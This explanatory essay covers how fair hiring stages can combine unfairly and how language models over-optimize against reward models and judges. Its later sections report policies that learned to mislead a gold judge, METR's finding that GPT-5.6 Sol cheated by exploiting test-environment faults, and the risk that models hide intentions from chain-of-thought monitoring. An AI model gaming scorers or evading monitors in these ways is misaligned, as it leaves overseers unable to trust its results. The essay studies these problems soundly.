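In group A, the same 50 people pass both the résumé screen and the test. In group B, the two results are independent, so only half of those who pass the screen also pass the test. The company hires twice as many people from group A, although the two groups have equal pass rates on the screen and the test considered separately. With five stages like these, it would hire 50 people from group A and about 3 from group B.

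The auditor could have found the problem by giving the online test only to people who had passed the résumé screen. All 50 in group A would then pass, but only 25 of the 50 in group B.

### Individual and group fairness

The résumé screen and the online test both satisfy *demographic parity*, which requires equal pass rates in every group. *Equal opportunity* requires equal pass rates only among qualified people. Both criteria are forms of *conditional parity*, under which people with the same stated qualifications must have the same chance of each outcome, whatever their group.

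*Individual fairness* requires a decision maker to treat similar people similarly. Let s(u) be the probability of selecting person u, and let D(u, v) be a distance between 0 and 1 that expresses how much u and v differ for the task at hand. A selection rule is individually fair if, for every two people,

|s(u) − s(v)| ≤ D(u, v)

The distance between two equally qualified people is 0, so they must have the same chance. The main practical difficulty is that someone has to supply the distances. *Fairness Under Composition* (Dwork and Ilvento, 2018) assumes the distances are given and studies the effect of combining several fair rules.

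### Fair parts that combine unfairly

Unfairness can begin before anyone applies. Suppose an employer and a grocery delivery service compete to show advertisements to Ana and Ben, who are equally qualified for the employer's job. The employer bids for each of them with probability 0.8. The grocery service bids for Ana with probability 0.5 and for Ben with probability 0.1, because Ana is more likely to order. If the grocery service wins whenever both bid, Ana sees the job advertisement with probability 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40, and Ben with probability 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72.

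Dwork and Ilvento prove that a different rule for breaking ties would not solve the problem in general. Unless every two people are either identical or completely different for a task, there are individually fair rules for the two tasks that become unfair when the tasks compete. One remedy is for the advertising platform to pick an advertiser at random and let only that one decide. This doesn't require the advertisers' cooperation, but the platform shows fewer advertisements. With a fair coin, Ana and Ben both see the job advertisement with probability 0.40, which lowers Ben's chance and does not raise Ana's.

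Applying to several employers can also widen a small difference. Suppose Carla and Dave are at distance 0.1, and each employer makes Carla an offer with probability 0.2 and Dave with probability 0.1. After five independent applications, Carla has at least one offer with probability 0.67 and Dave with probability 0.41, a gap of 0.26. After 30 applications the gap is only about 0.04, because both almost certainly have an offer. Adding a fair employer keeps a fair system fair if the existing system and the new employer each give everyone at least an even chance of an offer.

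Correcting a gap between groups can hide another gap within them. Suppose there are 100 qualified men and 100 qualified women, and 40 of the women are mothers. A household-goods company outbids the employer for all the mothers. The employer's advertisement reaches half of everyone else, or 50 men and 30 women. The employer notices the gap and bids more for women until 50 of them see the advertisement. It now reaches equal numbers of men and women, but none of the women is a mother.

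Testing more subgroups, as in the audits by Kearns and colleagues, would help only if the employer's files recorded who has children. Dwork and Ilvento note that such information is often missing and that employers may not be allowed to collect it.

### Unfair parts that combine fairly

The employer can also give Ana and Ben the same chance of seeing the advertisement by bidding for them with different probabilities. If it bids for Ana with probability 0.9 and for Ben with probability 0.5, Ana sees the advertisement with probability 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 and Ben with probability 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. An audit of the employer's bids alone will still find a violation of 0.4. Dwork and Ilvento describe a remedy of this kind, which adjusts the bidding rule of the advertiser that loses ties. To use it, the employer has to know how the other advertiser bids.

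Biswas and Rajan (2021), in *Fair Preprocessing*, found a similar offset in a program that predicts credit risk from German records. The rates of favourable predictions for women and men differed by 0.5 percentage points. When the researchers removed two data-preparation steps, the rate for women fell 11.7 points below the rate for men. One of the two steps, which keeps only the most informative columns, changed favourable predictions to unfavourable ones for 3.6 percent of the men and 1.1 percent of the women. This step favoured women, which offset a larger bias towards men elsewhere in the program.

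### When equal opportunity multiplies

Bower, Strauss and colleagues (2017), in *Fair Pipelines*, identify conditions under which an auditor can work out the fairness of a pipeline from its stages. They allow an employer to favour a minority deliberately, in order to correct an existing bias. A stage satisfies *(1 + ε)-equal opportunity* if

(1 + ε) × (pass rate of qualified majority applicants) ≤ pass rate of qualified minority applicants

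If the interview stage satisfies this with a factor of 1 + ε and the hiring stage with a factor of 1 + δ, the whole pipeline satisfies it with a factor of (1 + ε)(1 + δ).

In the example, 90 majority and 10 minority applicants compete for 20 interviews and 2 jobs. The same share of each group is qualified, and the company selects only qualified people.

| Factor for interviews | Factor for hiring | Expected minority interviews | Expected minority hires |
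|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 5 | 0.2 |
| 1/3 | 3 | 0.7 | 0.2 |

The result is the same whether the company favours minority applicants at the interview stage or the hiring stage. Bower and colleagues suggest the public may find the preference more acceptable at the interview stage.

The rule depends on three conditions. Everyone who gets the job must have had an interview. The hiring stage's pass rates must be measured only on people who had an interview, whereas the auditor in the opening example measured the online test's pass rates on everyone. At both stages, "qualified" must mean qualified for the job.

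The last condition is hard to meet when different people run the stages. Suppose each group has 40 applicants who could do the job, but only 36 of the 40 in the majority and 20 of the 40 in the minority have a good résumé. The company interviews half of the people with good résumés in each group and hires everyone it interviews. Each stage is fair by its own standard, yet the company hires 45 percent of the capable majority applicants (18 of 40) and 25 percent of the capable minority applicants (10 of 40).

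### Teams and promotions

So far, each person's result at a stage hasn't depended on who else is there. *Individual Fairness in Pipelines* (Dwork, Ilvento and Jagadeesan, 2020) studies what happens when it does. In the paper's main example, a company hires a team, or *cohort*, and later promotes its best performer. Here are two possible teams with each member's qualification and chance of promotion.

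| Team 1 | Qualification | Chance | Team 2 | Qualification | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 0.8 | 35% | Frank | 0.8 | 57% |
| Eve | 0.8 | 35% | George | 0.6 | 36% |
| Bob | 0.7 | 25% | Julia | 0.3 | 7% |
| Charlie | 0.5 | 5% | Ivan | 0.2 | 0% |
| Dan | 0.2 | 0% | Harriet | 0.1 | 0% |

The promotion rule is individually fair inside each team, because two members' chances never differ by more than their qualifications do, apart from rounding. But Frank has a much better chance than Alice, who is equally qualified, and George has a better chance than Bob, who is more qualified.

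Good intentions can produce this pattern. A company that struggles to keep minority employees might put its most talented minority recruits on the same team so they can support one another. They then compete with one another for promotion, while talented majority recruits each stand out on a weaker team. Spreading the minority recruits across weak teams would solve that problem, but it would lower their pay if everyone on a team got the same bonus, based on the team's performance.

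Two fair stages are enough to produce the largest possible unfairness. Suppose a company divides all applicants into teams, hires one team at random, and later gives every member the top score if the team is team 7 and zero otherwise. Everyone has the same chance of being hired, and the company treats all members of a team equally, but two identical applicants in different teams can still receive opposite scores.

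An auditor also has to decide whether to count people who were never hired. Suppose the company hires Alice and Bob with probability 0.1 each and, if they are hired, would certainly promote Alice but never Bob. Including the chance that they aren't hired, their probabilities of promotion are 0.1 and 0, a gap of 0.1. Given that both are hired, the gap is 1. Dwork and colleagues consider the second comparison more relevant when promotions come long after hiring, because employees will judge the job offer by what happens once they are hired.

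### Why these guarantees do not compose

By the hybrid argument, a pseudorandom generator remains safe after many uses if the seeds are independent and the class of tests includes every test obtained by fixing all but one of the strings. Audits of single hiring stages usually meet neither condition.

In the opening example, group A's two results are like the output of the generator that prints its seed twice, and group B's are like two independent seeds. Only a test that uses both results for the same applicant can tell these cases apart, and the auditor's class had no such test. As with decision OI, the guarantee has to cover a test of the final decision.

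If the stages decide independently about each person, individual fairness weakens only gradually. Suppose two applicants are a distance of 0.1 apart, and one passes each of two stages with probability 0.9 while the other passes each with probability 0.8. They pass both stages with probabilities of 0.81 and 0.64, a gap of 0.17. In general, the gap after k independent stages is at most k times the distance.

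An auditor can also recover a guarantee for groups by testing each stage on the people who reach it. If two groups pass each stage at the same rate, their overall pass rates are equal too. A guarantee for individuals is much harder to recover when results depend on the team. There are about 75 million ways to choose a team of five from 100 applicants, so the auditor will never observe most of the teams a given person could have joined.

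### What one dishonest stage can do

Suppose the company that sells the online test wants to keep out group B and can predict who will pass the résumé screen. In group A, the test passes the same 50 people as the résumé screen. In group B, it passes the 50 whom the résumé screen rejects. An audit of the test on all applicants still shows 50 passes in each group, but the employer hires 50 people from group A and nobody from group B.

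Somebody who controls only the first stage can also exploit an honest second stage. Say groups A and B each have two strong applicants (qualification 0.9) and two weak ones (0.3). A recruiter divides the eight applicants into four pairs and hires one pair at random. A manager later pays both members of the pair the same bonus, based on their average qualification.

| Pair | Average qualification |
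|---|---|
| Two strong applicants from A | 0.9 |
| One strong from B, one weak from A | 0.6 |
| One strong from B, one weak from A | 0.6 |
| Two weak applicants from B | 0.3 |

The recruiter's audit shows that every applicant has a one in four chance of being hired. The manager's audit shows equal bonuses within every pair. Yet strong applicants get a bonus based on 0.9 if they are from A and 0.6 if they are from B. Weak applicants get one based on 0.6 if they are from A and 0.3 if they are from B.

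Dwork and colleagues prove that a dishonest recruiter can do this under fairly general conditions. The recruiter lists the teams that suit their purpose, for instance those in which every minority member works beside a more qualified majority member. If similar applicants appear in similar numbers of the listed teams, and some of these teams together include every applicant exactly once, there is an individually fair way to pick a team at random from the list. Standard optimization software can find it. The fairness conditions restrict only how often the recruiter selects each person, not who that person's teammates are.

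Comparing bonuses across many pairs would reveal the difference between groups A and B. But an auditor might blame the manager, whose rule treats both groups alike, unless the records show how the recruiter formed the pairs.

### Designing one stage for the next

The company can design the hiring stage to stay fair under a family of later bonus or promotion rules, instead of checking the finished pipeline. Dwork and colleagues call this *robustness*. Whoever runs the later stage only has to say how differently their rules might treat similar people in different teams. Broadly, the hiring stage must then give similar applicants similar chances of ending up in each kind of team.

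They give methods for two families of rules. In one, replacing a team member with a similar person changes that person's score only slightly. The company gives similar applicants similar weights and puts each applicant into a pool with a probability equal to their weight. If the pool has at least as many people as the team needs, the company picks the team from it at random. Otherwise it draws a new pool. If the weights are suitably chosen and add up to at least 1.5 times the team size, the company needs fewer than two attempts on average for teams of 12 or more.

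This method forms teams almost at random, so it can't guarantee a mix of senior and junior staff. The other family allows more structure. Its rules depend only on how many people of each quality level are on the team. The company can fix these numbers and then choose fairly within each level, as long as it selects similar shares of people from levels close in quality.

No hiring method can keep the outcome fair under every later rule. Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla are equally qualified, and a rule gives both members of the hired pair a score of 0 for Ana and Ben, 1 for Ana and Carla, and 0.5 for Ben and Carla. Individual fairness requires the company to hire each pair equally often, so the average scores after hiring are 0.5 for Ana, 0.25 for Ben and 0.75 for Carla. The methods also assume that nobody changes the bonus rule after seeing the team, for instance because a manager dislikes the person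 who would get the largest bonus.

### Auditing the whole pipeline

An end-to-end audit compares the people who enter the pipeline with those who get the job. It catches unfairness from any combination of stages, but it needs far more applicants. *Algorithmic Hiring and Diversity* (Parasurama and Ipeirotis, 2025) analysed hiring records from eight American technology companies, where an average job posting attracted 233 applicants. About 36 passed the first screening and 2 received offers.

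Suppose an auditor wants an 80 percent chance of detecting that one group succeeds half as often as another. If the groups pass the first screening at rates of 15 and 7.5 percent, about 275 applicants from each group are enough, which takes two or three postings. If they receive offers at rates of 1 and 0.5 percent, the auditor needs about 4,700 from each group, or about 40 postings.

The records may also belong to different organizations. The advertising platform knows who saw the job advertisement, the software company has the scores, and the employer knows whom it hired. Parasurama and Ipeirotis note that LinkedIn trains its recruiting algorithm on recruiters' decisions because it has no data on how people later perform at work. The employer is usually best placed to link the stages from application onwards, but it may need the platform's help to find out who never saw the advertisement.

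Dwork and colleagues object that requiring fairness only of the pipeline as a whole gives the designers of each stage no guidance. It also makes the stages depend on each other, so a company that changes its bonus policy would have to recheck the whole pipeline. Robust hiring avoids this recheck if the new policy belongs to the agreed family, and it needs less data about final outcomes. However, it requires an agreed measure of distance between applicants, and somebody has to check that managers follow the agreed rules. I think an employer that controls all the stages should use robust hiring and also check the whole pipeline, or at least keep records linking all its decisions about each applicant.

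Recent audit methods for hiring software often measure its components separately. *Small Changes, Large Consequences* (2025) examines a pipeline that uses language models to find résumés that match a job and then summarize them. It measures whether small demographic changes to a résumé affect its ranking and, separately, whether they affect its summary. Neither measure alone shows how often the same applicant is disadvantaged at both stages.

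*Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) uses language models to write artificial résumés, keeping qualifications separate from demographic signals. It tests how software ranks them and corrects for the number of statistical tests. An auditor can produce as many of these résumés as needed, which solves the shortage of data at this stage. But artificial applicants can't attend a real interview, so the method doesn't replace an end-to-end audit.

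Experiments on real applicants can measure how one stage affects the final result. *Better Together* (2025) describes two experiments with an AI interview held before a recruiter draws up the shortlist. One randomizes which applicants are invited to the interview, and the other randomizes whether the recruiter sees the interview report. In both, the hiring manager makes the final decision without knowing which group an applicant was in. Apart from chance, any difference in final results between the groups is therefore due to the stage that the experiment varied.

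### Why a balanced shortlist is not enough

Many companies try to hire more women by requiring equal numbers of men and women on the shortlist. Suppose 200 men and 100 women with the same range of ability apply, and an algorithm shortlists the best 20 of each. If the manager ranks people exactly as the algorithm does and hires the best 15, we would expect 10 men and 5 women, the same as without the rule. The rule adds women who rank below the shortlisted men, and the manager then rejects them. If the manager's ranking is unrelated to the algorithm's, about half the hires will be women.

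Parasurama and Ipeirotis prove that, in their model, equal shortlists have less effect the more the manager and the algorithm agree. They then use data from 799,000 applications to estimate the effect for jobs where women were a minority of the applicants.

| Jobs | Women among applicants | On an equal shortlist | Among finalists |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 31% | 50% | 41% |
| Engineering and technical | 23% | 50% | 36% |

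The last column shows results from the model, in which managers are unbiased, rather than data from companies that tried the rule. Someone who saw women's share fall from 50 to 41 percent might still wrongly accuse the managers of discrimination.

The model also includes the problem from the opening example. If the algorithm agrees with the manager more closely about men than about women, the company hires fewer women. In the data, this difference in agreement averaged close to zero but varied considerably between job postings, so the two-screen problem seems to be a risk in particular jobs rather than a general pattern in these companies.

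The researchers propose choosing equal numbers of men and women whose predicted scores from the manager are as similar as possible. In simulations, this method produced the highest share of women among seven methods, with little loss in the expected quality of hires. Requiring the shortlist to match the applicant pool slightly reduced women's share, because women in these records were already shortlisted at higher rates.

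Equal shortlists also conflict with individual fairness. When 31 percent of 233 applicants are women, an equal shortlist of 36 includes about 25 percent of the women and 11 percent of the men. If both groups are equally talented, some women have a much better chance of an interview than equally qualified men. A company has to decide which kind of fairness it wants before an auditor can check for it.

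The proposed method also needs data from the later stage, because the algorithm has to predict the manager's judgement. Parasurama and Ipeirotis assume that managers won't change how they judge applicants in response to the new shortlists, an assumption that only a trial in real companies could test.

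## Language models trained against a judge or a scorer

The shortlisting method in the last case predicts what a manager will think of an applicant. Developers train language models with a similar prediction. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, people compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and a second model, the *reward model*, learns to give the preferred response a higher score. The developer then adjusts the language model, called the *policy*, so that its responses get high scores.

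Here the reward model is the test, and the policy determines which responses it scores. A reward model may score nearly all ordinary responses accurately, but training favours the ones it scores too highly, just as a search for primes with an unusual property can favour composite numbers that pass a primality test. Researchers call it *over-optimization* when further optimization against a reward model stops improving the responses or makes them worse.

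### A large model in place of human judgement

To measure over-optimization, researchers need to know how good the responses really are, and having people rate them all is expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the people with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the *gold* model. They used its labels on pairs of responses to train smaller *proxy* reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized policies against a proxy and used the gold score as the measure of quality.

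The simplest way to optimize is *best-of-n*. The policy writes n responses to a prompt, such as the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", and the developer keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

| n | Selected response | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Confused text about mussels | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | "A sponge" | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A description of a tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
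| 30,000 | A description of a pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

With ten responses, the one with the highest proxy score is the right answer. With 100, the top response has a much higher proxy score and a much lower gold score. Gold scores for a single question fluctuate like this, but the average over many questions rises smoothly and then falls. In the last row, the gold model scores the pothole above the sponge, which shows a weakness of the method.

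### KL distance and the fitted curves

The *Kullback–Leibler (KL) distance* measures how far optimization has moved a policy π from the original policy π₀:

KL = mean of log(π(y) / π₀(y)) over responses y drawn from π

Suppose the original policy gives two answers equally often, and the new one gives the first 90 percent of the time and the second 10 percent. With natural logarithms, the distance is 0.9 × log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5) = 0.37. For best-of-n, Gao and colleagues use log n − (n − 1)/n, which gives 1.4 for n = 10, 3.6 for n = 100 and 5.9 for n = 1,000.

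Writing d for the square root of the KL distance, they fitted two curves to the average gold score, with the original policy's score set to 0:

best-of-n: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

The coefficient α measures the initial gain, and β measures how much the proxy's errors reduce the gold score as optimization continues. If α = 1 and β = 0.25, for example, best-of-n reaches a gold score of 0.83 at n = 10, peaks at 1 around n = 150, and falls to 0.66 at n = 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000 and then tested it up to n = 60,000. The curve also fit the new data, which is better evidence for it than a good fit to the data used to choose it.

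*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning curve also fits methods that train the policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. The paper measured quality by how often GPT-4 preferred the responses.

Random errors in the proxy can't explain the fall alone. Suppose the proxy score is the true quality plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves with the same variance. Half of any gain in proxy score is then real, so quality keeps rising, though more slowly than the proxy score. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike those the proxy learned from. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping. In Manheim and Garrabrant's terms, this is a relation that fails at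 the extremes. Gao and colleagues thought their policies were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and warned that the curves may not hold for policies that can.

### The size of the proxy, the data and the policy

Larger proxies gave higher peaks and slower declines, and the coefficients changed smoothly with size. More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons, below which the proxies were barely better than chance.

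The larger policy didn't exploit the proxy faster than the smaller one, although two sizes are too few to establish a trend. The policy with 6 billion parameters started from a higher gold score than the one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimization. But both reached their highest gold score at almost the same KL distance, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the peak gain in gold score depends on the number of comparisons M. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons. The peak gain grew roughly with the square root of log M, and their theory implies that the KL distance a policy can usefully move grows with log M. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million would therefore only about double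 that distance.

Their explanation treats the quality of each response as a draw from a bell curve. Comparisons give information only about the responses they cover, and the best response improves slowly with more draws. The best of 1,000 is on average about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of a million about 4.9. The experiments clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or the square root of M. For the smallest proxy, however, log M fits about as well as the square root of log M, so the exact form is less certain than the slow growth. The researchers didn't test the law with human preferences or by training a policy.

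### Limits on optimization

Developers often subtract a penalty for KL distance from the reward. In the 2022 experiments, the penalty worked like stopping training early. Policies trained with it stayed closer to the initial policy, but at any given distance their gold scores were no better than those of policies trained without it.

In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained policies of 1 to 2 billion parameters with a standard penalty. The policies' gold scores levelled off instead of collapsing, while their proxy scores kept rising. By the end, 41 to 66 percent of the gain in proxy score had no matching gain in gold score. In an exploratory run with a looser penalty, the gold score fell further from its peak than in runs with tighter penalties. Limiting optimization can thus keep a policy's gold score from declining, but it doesn't correct the proxy.

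Whether limiting optimization helps depends on where the proxy's errors are. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) shows this with two proxies in a small model that can be solved exactly. The largest error is 0.9 for both, and the original policy has a true reward of 0.31. One proxy overrates outputs that are initially rare. Optimizing against it first raises the true reward to about 0.67, then lowers it to 0.40, so stopping early would help. The other proxy overrates the most common output, and optimizing against it lowers the true reward from the start. An auditor who knows only the size of a judge's worst error therefore can't tell whether limiting optimization makes the judge safe to train against.

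### Fresh labels, ensembles and spot checks

A developer can also collect new comparisons on the optimized policy's responses and retrain the reward model. Gao and colleagues estimated that splitting the same total distance d into k such rounds adds βd log k to the gold score. A second round would add 0.69βd, but a fourth would add only another 0.29βd. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, found a similar pattern in small models, where most methods improved little after three rounds and some over-optimization remained after four. Training each new reward model on the comparisons from all rounds worked best.

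Another remedy is an *ensemble*, which combines the scores of several reward models so that a policy can't gain as much from the errors of one. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) reported some success with this. But when Wang and colleagues rewarded a policy with the lower of two proxies' scores, the result was worse than with a single proxy. This may be because neither proxy could check facts, and an ensemble can't correct an error that all its members share.

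They also tried checking some of the policy's responses with the gold model during training. For these responses, they replaced the proxy score with the gold score and penalized the policy if the proxy score had been much higher. Afterwards, two models from another family compared the policy's responses from before and after this training.

| Change to training | How often the judges preferred the trained policy |
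|---|---|
| Penalty for long responses | 60.4% |
| Lower of two proxies' scores | 61.4% |
| None | 66.6% |
| Gold checks on 2% of responses, large fine | 67.2% |
| Gold checks on 20% of responses, small fine | 71.4% |
| Gold checks where two proxies disagreed strongly | 73.1% |

Frequent random checks worked better than rare ones, even though the fine multiplied by the chance of a check was the same for both. Targeted checks worked best overall, but were no more effective per check than random ones. Slightly more responses than expected had a disagreement just too small to trigger a check. This could be chance, but a policy that had learned the rule would be expected to produce the same pattern.

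The experiment also shows why a single probe can mislead an auditor. When asked about studies, laws and companies that don't exist, the policies invented details in 83 and 95 percent of cases before reinforcement learning. Training against one proxy raised these rates to 97 percent or more, while training against the other lowered them to 17 and 30 percent. The second proxy looks much better on this probe, but policies trained against it also left 67 and 98 percent of ordinary factual questions unanswered.

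### Larger judges and reasoning judges

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether better judges solve the problem. Their gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. They trained smaller judges to reproduce its scores, and some of these judges wrote out their reasoning before scoring. They then trained policies against each judge. An agreement score of 100 means that a judge matches the gold judge perfectly.

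| Judge used in training | Agreement | Policies' gold scores |
|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters, no reasoning | 87.8 | Rise, then fall |
| The same, with written grading criteria | 89.7 | Rise, then fall |
| 8 billion, reasoning, not trained on the gold judge's reasoning | 86.0 | Fail to reach a high level |
| 4 billion, reasoning, trained on the gold judge's reasoning | 85.9 | Keep rising |
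| 8 billion, reasoning, trained on the gold judge's reasoning | 89.3 | Keep rising |

Among the judges that didn't reason, larger ones delayed the turning point and raised the peak, but every policy trained against them ended up over-optimized. A KL penalty didn't prevent this. Agreement on a fixed set of responses was a poor predictor of a judge's performance in training. The judges with the second-highest and the lowest agreement in the table both produced policies that kept improving.

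The last two judges seem to have removed the turning point, but the researchers read the responses of an 8-billion-parameter policy trained against the 4-billion-parameter judge and found that it had learned to mislead the gold judge instead of doing the task. Rewriting the gold judge's instructions to guard against this didn't help. The responses also misled GPT-4.1, the judge in a public benchmark, where the policy ranked above several much stronger models in creative writing.

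A small policy therefore found a weakness in a far larger judge without training against it directly. The optimizer doesn't need to be more capable than the auditor overall if it can try many responses and the auditor's scoring method stays fixed.

### What a model cannot establish about the truth

If Liu and colleagues had looked only at gold scores, they might have reported a success. A falling gold score is good evidence that a policy is exploiting errors in the proxy, but a rising one is weaker evidence that the responses are improving, because the policy may be exploiting errors the proxy and the gold model share.

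Nearly all of these experiments have this limitation. Even *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), which proposes a remedy, measures the remedy's success with an 8-billion-parameter reward model or with GPT-4.1 Nano. Researchers usually choose a gold model much larger than the proxy, to imitate human preferences that are too complex for the proxy to capture. The difference in size makes the proxy's errors visible, but the gold model can still be wrong.

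Wang and colleagues averaged two gold models and checked them against judges from an unrelated family, which agreed with them on about 86 percent of pairs. This makes the results less likely to depend on one model's quirks, but all the models could still share errors, such as a preference for confident answers.

Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their design leaves out the difference between what people's labels reward and what people actually want. The hospital score had a similar problem, since it predicted cost accurately but the hospitals cared about health. To measure that difference for language models, researchers would need either tasks with answers that anyone can verify or experts to examine the responses of heavily optimized policies.

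### A measurement that depends on how cheating counts

Tasks with checkable answers can have a similar problem, because a model may satisfy an automatic scorer without doing the task as intended. In June 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported such a case in its tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR wanted to estimate the model's *50% time horizon*, which eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) describes as the time people would need for tasks that the model completes half the time.

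METR counts a model as cheating if it improves its result by exploiting faults in the test environment or using a strategy the task forbids. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic software.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
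| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

A model's measured success rate depends on how cheating is counted. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves two honestly, fails three honestly and cheats on five. Its success rate is 20 percent if cheating counts as failure and 70 percent if it counts as success. Discarding the five attempts where it cheated gives 40 percent, but this assumes that the model would have done as well on those tasks as on the others. The 40 percent figure is too high if the model cheats mainly on tasks it can't solve, while 20 percent is too low if it could have solved the tasks honestly.

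Discarding attempts also left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks, which is partly why the middle interval is so wide. METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It concluded from other benchmark results and the long-term trend that the model was probably not far ahead of its competitors. (OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, but METR states that it didn't change its conclusions in response.)

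### Tests kept out of training

The cheating was at least visible, and METR finds it reassuring that OpenAI detected and reported undesirable behaviour. OpenAI could do so partly because it doesn't train its models against their *chain of thought*, the text in which a model reasons before it answers. Such training could teach a model to hide its intentions. METR could become more worried if future models showed much less bad behaviour, because they might have learned to evade detection.

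The main argument for keeping some tests out of training is that once training rewards a model for passing a test, bad models may pass it as often as good ones. A pass would then no longer be evidence that a model is good.

But training on a good test can still pay if it produces more good models in the first place. Suppose 20 percent of training runs produce a good model. Good models pass a test 90 percent of the time and bad ones 30 percent. If the developer keeps the test out of training and repeats the whole process until a model passes, the chance that this model is good is

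(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 43%

This takes between two and three runs on average. Suppose instead that the developer trains on the test and every model passes. The test is then useless for selection, but the developer is still better off after a single run if training on the test raises the share of good models to 60 percent, and worse off if the share rises only to 30 percent.

The calculation favours training on the test when extra runs are expensive, or when training can change a model's behaviour before the model is capable enough to fake a pass. It favours keeping the test out of training when a model can easily pass without the quality the test is meant to measure. A held-out test also helps a developer identify training methods that rarely produce good models, which may be more useful than rejecting one model at a time.

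Nobody can tell from a test used in training whether the share of good models rose to 60 percent or to 30. For example, Wang and colleagues improved the policy by using gold scores in training, but the gold model was then no longer a neutral measure, so they relied on separate judges. A developer that trains on its best test needs another test good enough to show whether the training worked. The second test also loses value if the developer keeps changing the training in response to its results.

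## A debate protocol built on outcome indistinguishability

In the last case, a judge scored complete responses, and the policies learned to exploit its errors. The judge has a smaller task in *debate*, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018. Two AI systems argue about an answer until their disagreement narrows to one point that a person can check, and the winner gets the reward. If the rules are right, training the systems to win also trains them to answer correctly.

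*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) gives an example in which one system, the coder, writes a large change to a program and another, the reviewer, reviews it. The reviewer claims that a function returns a wrong value. The coder traces through the function and cites the documentation of a library the function uses. The reviewer replies that the live system runs a different version of that library. A person can then settle the dispute by checking which version the live system runs, without reading the rest of the code.

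The 2018 proposal included a proof that a polynomial-time judge could settle any problem in PSPACE through debate. But the proof assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power. A real debater may know that an argument is wrong and still be unable to find the mistake.

### A flaw that neither debater can find

Suppose the question is whether a 617-digit number x is prime, and x is the product of two large primes of similar size. Both debaters can run the Miller–Rabin test, so both know that x is composite. The dishonest debater still claims that x is prime. It splits the numbers from 2 to √x into ten intervals and claims that none of them contains a factor of x.

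Both debaters know that one of the ten claims must be false. But if a debater could always tell which one, it could factor x by repeating the process, and nobody knows an efficient way to do that. In an ordinary recursive debate, the honest debater has to pick an interval to challenge, with a one in ten chance of picking the right one. The dishonest debater then splits that interval into ten, and the honest debater has to guess again. Getting down to single numbers takes about 308 rounds, so the probability of guessing right every time is about 10^(−308).

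In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano called this the *obfuscated arguments problem*. They didn't expect the factoring example to cause trouble, because the honest debater could explain to the judge that primality testing is much easier than factoring. They were more worried by debates between people about physics questions involving icebergs, a circular train track and a ball on a string.

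A dishonest debater in these debates could repeatedly pick a related subclaim that is probably true if the debater's answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. After ten such steps, a debater with a wrong answer has about five false claims that it may treat as true, so it can easily defend almost any conclusion, even without knowing which five are false.

Honest arguments looked much the same. Two of them had about 30 claims each when less than half of the argument had been written, and the judge often needed to be at least 99 percent sure of a single step. In both kinds of debate, one side says an error somewhere is unlikely, the other says it is likely, and nearly every step that anyone checks is correct.

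Barnes and Christiano concluded that if the honest debater's computing power is limited, a judge can essentially trust only conclusions that the debater could verify with that power. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2024) later gave a protocol that works within this limit, in which the honest debater needs only polynomially many steps, even against an opponent that uses exponentially many. But according to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the debaters must write out the complete argument in a form that people could judge. For the program, that would mean documentation that answers every plausible criticism in advance.

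### Probabilities instead of a choice

*Prover-estimator debate* keeps the recursion but changes the opponent's role. One system, the *prover*, answers the question and splits its answer into subclaims. The other, the *estimator*, only has to estimate how likely each subclaim is to be true, rather than choose one to attack.

1. The prover answers yes or no, and the estimator gives a probability that the correct answer is yes. The prover gets a small initial reward in proportion to the probability that the estimator assigned to its answer.
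2. The prover says whether the estimator's probability for the current claim is too low, too high or about right. It then splits the claim into q subclaims.
3. The estimator gives a probability to each of the 2^q combinations of true and false subclaims. These imply a new probability for the current claim.
4. The prover receives, on average, stake × s × (new probability − old probability), where s is 1 for "too low", −1 for "too high" and 0 for "about right". The estimator pays this amount, or receives it if it is negative.
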